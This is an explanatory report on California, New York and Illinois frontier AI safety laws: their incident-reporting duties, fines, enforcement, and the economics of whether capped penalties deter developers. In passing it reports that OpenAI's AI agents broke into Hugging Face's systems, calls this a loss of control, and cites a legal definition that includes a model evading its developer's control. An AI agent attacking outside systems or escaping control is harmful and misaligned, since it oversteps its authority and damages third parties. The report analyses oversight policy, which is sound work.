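# Do State AI Safety Laws Bind Developers? Penalties, Enforcement, Incident Reports and Whistleblowers

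## What the state laws require and who enforces them

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for limiting catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. A developer that fails to do so can be fined.

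The laws affect competition as well as safety. A developer that holds back a model for more safety work falls behind rivals that release theirs. A law that binds all developers could remove that disadvantage if each one believes the state will enforce it against the others. If the penalties for a breach are small, developers will still be under pressure to move fast.

### Why a promise to be careful may not hold

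Suppose two firms have comparable models almost ready for release, and each can spend three more months on safety testing or skip it. As an illustration, say each earns $100 million if both test and $70 million if both skip. If only one skips, it reaches customers first and earns $140 million, while the other earns $50 million. Skipping pays better whatever the rival does, since $140 million is more than $100 million and $70 million is more than $50 million. So both skip, and each earns $30 million less than if both had tested.

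Skipping the tests is a form of defection, which means breaking a safety duty, or meeting it in name only, to gain time or money over rivals that keep it. The two firms could promise each other to test, but neither would have much reason to believe the other. A promise becomes a credible commitment when others believe it because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

A fine can supply that cost if the expected penalty is large enough. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the state detects the breach, sues over it and proves it. In the example, it must exceed $40 million to make testing the better choice whatever the rival does. At $30 million, one firm would still skip testing, because doing so while its rival tests would bring in $110 million after the penalty. The law also has to bind both firms. If it binds only one, that firm tests and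 its rival skips. The firm that tests then earns $50 million, less than the $70 million it would have made with no law.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes such a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would gain from cooperating but each expects to do better by defecting. Competition that hurts companies often helps the public, as a price war does. According to the paper, a race on safety is harmful if it pushes safety below both the socially best level and the level the companies themselves would prefer. The argument that a safety law helps developers therefore assumes that they want to be more cautious than they can be when acting alone.

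Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It dropped that approach in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations alone. Some of its own promises explicitly depend on what competitors do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it can. It makes a similar promise for when it is clearly in the lead, and says it might pause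 in other cases too.

A company is not neutral when it explains why it loosened its own promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second justification, which has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher level of capability would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. By not making such a declaration, a developer could make a safety duty ineffective without openly breaking it.

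*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes that without outside enforcement, companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards, even when they mean to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this idea in a formal game and finds cases where regulation leaves both players better off and the technology safer. It calls regulation a "commitment device" and shows that both players would pay for it, up to the amount they jointly gain. However, the players are business partners rather than rivals, since one builds a general model, the other fine-tunes it, and they share the profit. The paper also finds that for some ways of sharing the profit, a weak rule led the builder of the general model to cut its spending on safety. The product then met only the legal minimum, which was below the level of safety the two firms would have reached with no rule.

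### What developers must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same two thresholds (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and so does Illinois.

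The duties centre on catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

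Each large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the protections it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The final New York text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), goes a little further by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects. That wording may give New York better grounds for rejecting a vague framework.

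The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Neither statute requires changes to make the framework stricter. The framework may not be the safety policy a company is known for. Anthropic, for example, says it deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks.

The second required document is a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in the system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a model. The law allows redactions to protect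 trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

The transparency report covers only models that developers make available to others. For models it uses internally, a large frontier developer sends the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer chooses that other schedule in California, but the regulator has to agree to it in New York.

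The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, large or not. It covers a short list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, it must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states require the developer to warn an authority that can act on it, such as the police, within 24 hours.

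Frontier developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that departed from its framework and then reported full compliance could break two duties. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

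### Who can punish a breach

California enforces its law through civil penalties, which a court can order a violator to pay to the state without a criminal conviction. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies them to a large frontier developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", makes a forbidden statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can bring the civil action to recover it.

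This section penalizes only large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report incidents but faces no penalty under this section if it doesn't. The section does not define a single violation, leaving unclear whether the same lapse in five models counts once or five times. It allows the attorney general to seek only monetary penalties and does not let the state halt the training or release of a model.

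Illinois joined the two larger states on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act, the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted versions of its published documents, then publish the auditor's report with suitable redactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. As of December 2026, that standard rests on California's law, the only one of the three in force.

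| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Penalty cap | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
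| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives incident reports but has no power to fine anyone. Its online portal is open to both developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. It may pass incident reports to other state agencies, but the statute does not require it to alert the attorney general. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will see only a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027.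 Employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents can separately report to the attorney general with legal protection.

New York gives its regulator broader powers than California does. The new office sits inside the Department of Financial Services. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes that the department already has experience with reports of cyber incidents. The office can write rules to carry out the act and may consider additional reporting requirements, a power that has no close equivalent in California. It must also consider sending incident reports to the state's attorney general, who alone can sue for the main penalties.

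The office can impose one small penalty itself. A large frontier developer must file a statement identifying itself, its owners and a contact, and pay a share of the office's costs, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. New York will also publish a list of the developers that have filed.

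Illinois requires developers to report incidents to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, so the official who can sue learns of them directly.

### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws specifies how safe a model must be. Each developer sets its own thresholds and protections, and the state can then hold the developer to them. The first version of New York's act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required yearly audits. But Cooley reports that the amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions and a section protecting whistleblowers, and cut the maximum fines.

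California's legislators acknowledged the limits of SB 53 in their findings, which describe its aim as more transparency and add that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law similarly, as relying on companies to design their own risk management, letting public bodies check their claims, and producing evidence for later policy. SB 53 could do all of this without making any developer more cautious.

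This affects the argument from competition. A California State Senate press release says that SB 53 turns voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it described that field more narrowly, as one "where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", which fits the bill's text better. In the two-firm example, one firm could commit to three months of testing in its framework and the other to two weeks, and both would comply. The law would stop each firm from quietly dropping its promise, but the second could still get to market first.

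The laws also do not require a licence. New York and Illinois make large frontier developers file a statement before they operate, but neither statute lists grounds on which the state could refuse it, so the filing works as a register. Members of the public, customers and rival companies cannot sue over a breach. New York and Illinois expressly bar such suits, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. A California employee who suffers retaliation for raising a concern can sue, but only over the retaliation.

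All three statutes preserve duties and remedies under other laws, so older laws remain available. California used them in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by its AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in its caption.

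## Four views on whether the laws bind

Lawmakers, companies and campaigners disagree about whether laws this light can hold a developer to its own safety plan. Most take one of four positions: that the fines are too small, that publicity matters more than fines, that the laws miss the conduct that matters, or that states should not be the ones enforcing such rules. Some hold more than one. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended it in February 2026 as a way to expose bad safety plans. In September he said that his earlier, stricter bill would have covered an incident that SB 53 missed.

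### The fines are too small

A developer that thinks only about money will compare the fine with what it gains from breaking the law. Stanford Law School's January post *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) grants that a penalty of up to $1 million gives the state some leverage, but argues that it "may prove trivial" beside the companies' revenues and market values. The day after Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) counted five Bay Area companies under the law (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), with a combined market value of nearly $5.7 trillion.

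It is more useful to compare a fine with what the company gained from the violation than with its market value, because no company risks its entire market value on one late report or one skipped test. In the two-firm example, a firm that skipped safety testing while its rival tested earned an extra $40 million. At $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove more than 40 violations for the fines to exceed that gain, even if it was certain to catch the firm.

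Legislators first proposed larger penalties. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, though his veto message said that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of what a developer spent on computing to train the model for a first offence, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offence would have started at roughly $10 million and risen with the cost of training. New York's legislature also cut its caps by nine-tenths, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million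 for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

SB 53 penalises breaches of the developer's duties and leaves the harm itself to other laws, so one popular version of the complaint goes too far. The San Francisco Public Press divided the $1 million maximum penalty by 50 deaths and arrived at $20,000 per life. A developer whose model caused 50 deaths might owe several penalties under SB 53 or none, and the victims' families could still sue it under ordinary law.

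Some advocates of strict rules see value in even a small fine. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, criticised SB 53 on other grounds but told the San Francisco Public Press that technology companies are "very transactional", so even a low fine sends a message. Without one, she said, they would have no reason to comply. In September 2025 three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, called the same $1 million fine "excessive" for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it.

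The business groups and the critics may both be right, since a $1 million fine is large for a misfiled form but very small for a breach that puts a developer three months ahead of a rival. The critics' argument about serious breaches holds only if such a breach earns the developer more than its total costs, including the fine, lost customers, departing staff and lawsuits under other statutes.

### Publicity matters more than the fine

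Many of SB 53's defenders rely on those other consequences. Their reasoning comes from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published its final report in June 2025. The group noted that developers know more about the abilities and dangers of their models than anyone else does. As a warning, it cited the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. Requiring developers to publish their risk assessments and safety practices lets outsiders check them, an approach the group called "trust but verify".

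Ziosi and colleagues developed the idea in their Carnegie report of November 2026. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, described its transparency rules as "evidence-generating policy" in September 2025 and said that nobody really knew yet what the harms would be. On this view, the law can be useful before it deters anyone. The Carnegie report is not a fully independent second opinion, because Cuéllar, who led the working group, also helped write it. He has since joined Anthropic.

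Wiener made a more combative case at a conference in Washington in February 2026. Critics had complained that SB 53 lets developers grade their own homework. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports that he answered that the public and outside experts do the grading. They can tell a company that its protocols are good, "cruddy" or missing, he said, "and the world will know". He also thought it was too soon to judge whether the law was working.

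Some of that grading had already begun. The same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without extra protections that the company's own safety rules required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group could check the release against OpenAI's published rules, and since January 2026 a developer that departs from such rules also breaks a statute. Companies can also be sued over their public claims under older laws. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, announced a suit in November accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public.

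Anthropic gave a competitive reason for backing SB 53. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, the company wrote that without the bill, developers of increasingly powerful models "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It added that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many of its rivals already did, and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. So Anthropic expected the law to stop companies from backsliding, which is a more modest aim than making them safer. The bill would also require little change from Anthropic, which by its own account already followed the practices that the bill would impose on its competitors.

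Stanford Law School's post rejects the theory that publicity will discipline frontier AI companies. Under that theory, bad publicity drives away investors and customers and leads shareholders to demand reform, and the fear of it encourages compliance even where the state seldom sues. The post notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and nutrition labels did not end obesity. Those cases show that disclosure was not enough by itself, but it may still have changed how banks and food companies behaved.

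A more awkward objection comes from the working group's own report, which said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. The law now depends on outsiders being able to tell from the developer's own redacted documents whether it kept its promises, and on customers, investors, employees or judges penalizing it if it did not.

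### The laws miss the conduct that matters

For some critics, the laws' scope matters more than the size of the fine, because a larger fine has no effect on conduct that breaks no rule. If the state has no chance of proving a violation, the expected penalty is zero whether the cap is $1 million or $30 million. One example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

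Wiener made his criticism a month later, telling Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047". The vetoed bill would have required developers to take reasonable measures against critical harm, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors every year. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, argued in the same article that those audits and obligations could have helped prevent such a loss of control. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, also called the veto a mistake.

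SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can test what it would have done, and Wiener, who was running for Congress at the time, referred only to "multiple state pathways" by which it could have applied. The narrower point, that SB 53 did not require a report, is solid because the state's own official conceded it. It is less clear whether this is a defect. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", and Newsom's office said the state can update SB 53 as threats change. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, partly sided with the critics when it asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

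Other critics object that developers write the rules themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a November brief from an advocacy group, argues that the law lets a large company publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing". A company can drop a promise by publishing a new version. SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk, even one it discovers in a model already in use. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", then be honest about it and don't violate it. He was accusing OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard, so by his own account a company can still violate it. Wiener, who rejected the complaint about homework in February, does not share this part of the criticism.

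Violations may also be hard to detect. According to the brief, SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore expects the state to act only in "fairly egregious cases". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that handled the bill, gave some support to that concern when she said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The audits in Illinois should make compliance easier to check, but they will not stop a developer from choosing an undemanding plan.

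The brief argues against making SB 53 the national standard, but calls it a good first step for California. On 4 September 2026 the legislators behind the three laws, Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech, asked the leading companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of AI development, with outside parties verifying that each company kept to it. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from Scott Wiener's office, stresses that the pact would not replace state or federal law. But the legislators would probably not have made this request unless they thought the duties in their laws were not slowing the race enough. A private pact would also face a familiar problem, since each company has to believe the others will keep it.

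The critics are right only if it is common for a developer to act recklessly without triggering a report, departing from its framework or leaving proof that a court would accept. A single missed incident, however serious, can't show that this is common.

### States are the wrong enforcers

The White House holds that if each state writes its own safety law, a single model could be subject to fifty sets of definitions, deadlines and regulators, and its developer would spend money on compliance that might have gone into research or safety. President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws in December 2025, a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The order also links states' AI laws to their federal broadband funding.

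In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI made a less drastic request, that the state treat a developer as compliant if it followed federal or international frameworks. SB 53 partly does this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's own, provided that the federal rule is at least as strict.

Trade associations have focused on cost and clarity. David London of the Business Software Alliance warned in BSA's *In 2026, California’s AI Debate Should Focus on Adoption, Workforce Readiness* (2026) that "duplicative or unclear compliance structures" could slow the adoption of AI and deter investment. He was writing about California's AI legislation in general, including laws on companion chatbots and on watermarking AI-generated content, and he asked the state for clearer rules without calling on Congress to take over. The three groups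 that objected to the $1 million fine also wanted changes to SB 53, partly because it puts its main duties on companies with high revenue, although, they argued, a smaller developer can build a dangerous model too. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and quoted the working group's caution against thresholds based on a developer's size.

Some supporters of strict rules would also prefer a national law. Anthropic said in its letter supporting SB 53 that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level", but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on what to do. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said in September 2026 that he did not regret opposing SB 1047 and that federal regulation was "the better way". Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law with minimum standards, outside verification and emergency powers. Their aims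 differ from those of a company that supports a national rule because it expects a lighter one.

Wiener replies that Congress has not written the rule. He told the February conference that it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and also forbid the states to act. He thought SB 53 would make a good national standard, though not the only one. In September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. If state laws were preempted, meaning displaced by federal law, before a federal replacement existed, developers would be left with the voluntary promises they made before 2026.

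The case against state regulation depends on two predictions. The first is that state laws will differ enough to make complying with several much more expensive than complying with one. New York's amendments are evidence against this, since they brought its law closer to California's, though dozens of legislatures have yet to act. The second is that a federal rule will be adopted and will be at least as enforceable as the state laws it displaces.

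### The questions that divide them

Six questions separate the four positions, and most of them concern facts that someone could in principle find out.

1. Is the fine large enough? Critics of the penalties say that a serious breach will earn a developer far more than it could owe. Defenders of disclosure can concede this, as long as a public breach is expensive in other ways.

2. Would the state find out? A breach inside a company may come to light through an incident report, an employee or an outside watchdog. The Hugging Face attack raised doubts about the reports, and SB 53 protects only some employees. The legislature removed contractors from its whistleblower protections before passing it.

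3. Could the state prove a violation? A framework that makes specific promises gives a court something to measure conduct against. A vague one may leave nothing to prove, and the company that has to follow the framework also decides how specific it is.

4. Would an attorney general sue? Stanford Law School warns of a bottleneck in California, where the attorney general has to weigh AI cases against consumer protection, antitrust, environmental and civil rights work. A wealthy defendant with good lawyers makes the choice harder.

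5. Do the duties reach every serious competitor, and will they last? A developer that expects a rival to escape the law, or expects Congress to abolish it, has less reason to accept a delay. Small developers, foreign ones and federal preemption all bear on this.

6. Would tougher enforcement make developers safer? Heavier penalties raise the cost of a breach, but they also raise the cost of admitting one. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on an earlier draft of the bill, proposed shielding employees' anonymous reports and the summaries of them from private litigants, while still letting regulators see them. Without some protection of that kind, a company afraid of its own records may write less down. With too much, people whom an AI system has harmed could lose the evidence they need to sue.

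## Whether the fines are large enough to matter

The usual way to judge a fine comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

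Becker writes the expected value of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the offender's income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the probability of conviction, and U is how much the offender values each outcome. If the offender is risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money, the formula reduces to Y − pf. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine then deters as much as a certain fine of $100.

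A developer can commit several violations at once, and it can lose more than the fine. Allowing for both, defection pays if

G > p × n × F + L

G is what the developer gains by breaking its duty. p is the chance that the state catches the developer and makes it pay, n is the number of violations the court counts, and F is the fine for each violation. L is all the developer's other expected losses, such as those from losing customers and staff or from lawsuits under other statutes. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the state proves either all n violations or none.

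Doubling the chance of being caught (p) deters a risk-neutral offender as much as doubling the fine (F). But raising p costs the state more, because it has to pay for investigators and courts, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few and fine them enormous amounts. SB 53 rules that policy out by capping F at $1 million. Better detection can only partly make up for the cap, since p can't rise above 1.

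Many judges believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker showed that in his model this is true only of people who like taking risks, and early estimates for seven major felonies, including burglary and car theft, suggested that offenders did. But a company with billions in revenue has little reason to seek or fear a $1 million gamble, so equal percentage changes in the probability of a fine (p) and its size (F) should affect it about equally.

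### A million dollars against a week's delay

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.002% of that, or about ten and a half minutes of revenue. For a developer just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the same fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours' worth.

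These percentages show that either company could easily pay. Whether it would rather pay than comply depends on G, and revenue is a poor guide to G. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue sells about $960 million a week, but delaying a new model for a week costs it far less. Customers keep paying for the existing models, some sales of the new model are only postponed, and the company saves the cost of running it. Suppose the new model would add 20% to sales and half of that increase would go to costs. A week's delay would then reduce profit by about $96 million. The loss could be larger if customers switch to a rival that week and stay there.

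Suppose that skipping a week of safety testing gains the company $100 million, that it has a 30% chance of having to pay, and that it expects no other losses. Each violation at the maximum adds $300,000 to the expected fine, so the state would need to prove 334 violations to make testing the cheaper choice. Both the $100 million and the 30% are guesses, because nobody outside the companies knows what a week is worth to them, and the state's record under SB 53 is too short for anyone to estimate that chance.

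The table below gives the smallest number of violations for which the fines would exceed gains of different sizes, including the $40 million from the two-firm example, if the court imposes the maximum each time and the company loses nothing else. The New York column also assumes that the higher cap of $3 million for later violations applies to every violation after the first in the same lawsuit.

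| Gain from the breach | California, certain to pay | California, 30% chance | New York, 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| $10 million | 11 | 34 | 12 |
| $40 million | 41 | 134 | 46 |
| $100 million | 101 | 334 | 112 |

Fines outweigh the gain from a smaller breach after far fewer violations. If publishing a document on time costs a developer $50,000 in staff and legal work, an expected fine of $300,000 for a single violation is enough to make it comply. Capped fines could therefore work well for enforcing the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports, which cost little to meet. They work least well for enforcing framework commitments that could delay a release. Incident reports fall in between because filing the form costs little, but admitting the incident may be expensive.

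The other losses, L, can also matter more than the fine. If the company in the $100 million example expects a breach to cost it $70 million in lost business and other lawsuits, fines have to cover only the remaining $30 million, which takes 101 violations instead of 334. If it expects those losses to exceed $100 million, it will comply even without a fine. People who think bad publicity is enough to make developers comply are in effect claiming that L is large. They may be right for some breaches, but L also depends on whether anyone finds out about the breach.

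### How many violations a court would count

The most uncertain number in the formula is n, because the California Legislature gave courts no rule for counting violations of SB 53.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test for dangerous capabilities before each release. It releases a model without running the test, then says in a transparency report, a blog post and a letter to customers that it followed the framework. If a court counted one violation for each duty, it would find two, the broken promise and the false statements, and the maximum fine would be $2 million. If it counted each false statement separately, it would find four violations, and the maximum would be $4 million. If it also counted the broken promise as a new violation for each day the untested model was on sale, 90 days would bring the total to 93 violations and $93 million. The same lapse in several models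 could multiply any of these totals.

If a developer has a 30% chance of having to pay, the three ways of counting violations give expected fines of $600,000, $1.2 million and $27.9 million. Only the daily count gives a fine anywhere near the gains in the examples. If only the days counted as violations, the breach would have to last 334 days for the expected fine to exceed a gain of $100 million.

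California courts have sometimes counted violations by the day without explicit instruction. In *People ex rel. Flippo v. Silva* (2017), a case under the Unfair Competition Law, the court apparently imposed a separate penalty for each day that certain sales were pending, totaling $21,500. The attorney general could argue that a developer breaks its framework each day it keeps an untested model on the market.

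A developer would have a good argument that SB 53 doesn't count each day of a violation separately, because California's legislators say so explicitly when they want a daily count. *Business and Professions Code section 17535.5*, which punishes people who defy certain court orders, makes each day of continuing conduct "a separate and distinct violation", but SB 53 has no such sentence. New York's act charges $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement but sets no daily rate for its main penalties, which suggests that its drafters saw the two differently.

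SB 53 bases the fine on the violation's severity, which may also work in the developer's favour. Business and Professions Code section 16755.1, part of California's antitrust law, has the same $1 million cap per violation, but it requires courts to consider any relevant circumstances the parties present, including the number of violations, how long the misconduct lasted, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's net worth. SB 53 mentions only severity. A judge could therefore treat a three-month breach as one severe violation deserving the full $1 million, rather than as 90 separate violations.

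A high maximum fine per violation may lead courts to count fewer violations. Becker suggests that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. A judge who might accept thousands of violations at $2,500 each would probably hesitate to do so at $1 million each. A defendant could also invoke the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

The calculations so far assume the maximum fine, so they show the law at its strongest. If a court imposed half the maximum, as one did in California's case against Johnson & Johnson, the number of violations needed to outweigh a $100 million gain would rise from 334 to 667. Delay weakens the fine further. For a company that expects a 10% yearly return on its money, a $1 million fine paid six years from now costs only about $564,000 in today's terms.

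### How the caps fell

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have avoided part of this problem by making the maximum fine rise with the cost of training the model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) set the cap at 10% of the market price of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. At a 30% chance of paying, the expected fine for two violations would have been $120 million, enough to outweigh the gain from a week's delay. Under SB 53, it would take 334 violations for the expected fine to outweigh that gain.

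But SB 1047's percentages applied to fewer cases than that comparison suggests. They covered violations that killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a test but caused no harm might have owed nothing under that clause. The bill also let the attorney general seek other remedies for any violation, including damages and an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction could have removed the gain from a breach by keeping the model off the market.

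After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 switched to fixed dollar amounts for fines. Legislators later cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, one of several changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says they made "to address opposition concerns". They also raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. The maximum fine for the smallest company covered by the main duties therefore fell from 10% of yearly revenue to 0.2%.

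New York's cuts followed a similar course. Andrews reported the present caps in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* when Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and Morrison Foerster confirms that the later amendment put them into the statute. According to Andrews, the changes came after the technology industry pushed back against the stronger safeguards the sponsors wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the resulting act, mainly because two large states would now have similar rules.

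Assuming a 30% chance of having to pay, 12 violations would have been enough for the expected fines to outweigh a $100 million gain under New York's original caps of $10 million and $30 million. It now takes 112. Under California's SB 53, the number rose from 34 to 334. The cuts made a large difference for a breach worth a few million dollars, which one or two of the old fines could have deterred. They matter less for a company of OpenAI's size deciding whether to hold back an important model. The old $10 million cap equaled an hour and three quarters of OpenAI's sales, so a California court would still have had to find dozens of violations for the fines to outweigh a large gain. Fixed caps also shrink relative to the companies as they grow, and SB 53's penalty section doesn't adjust even for inflation.

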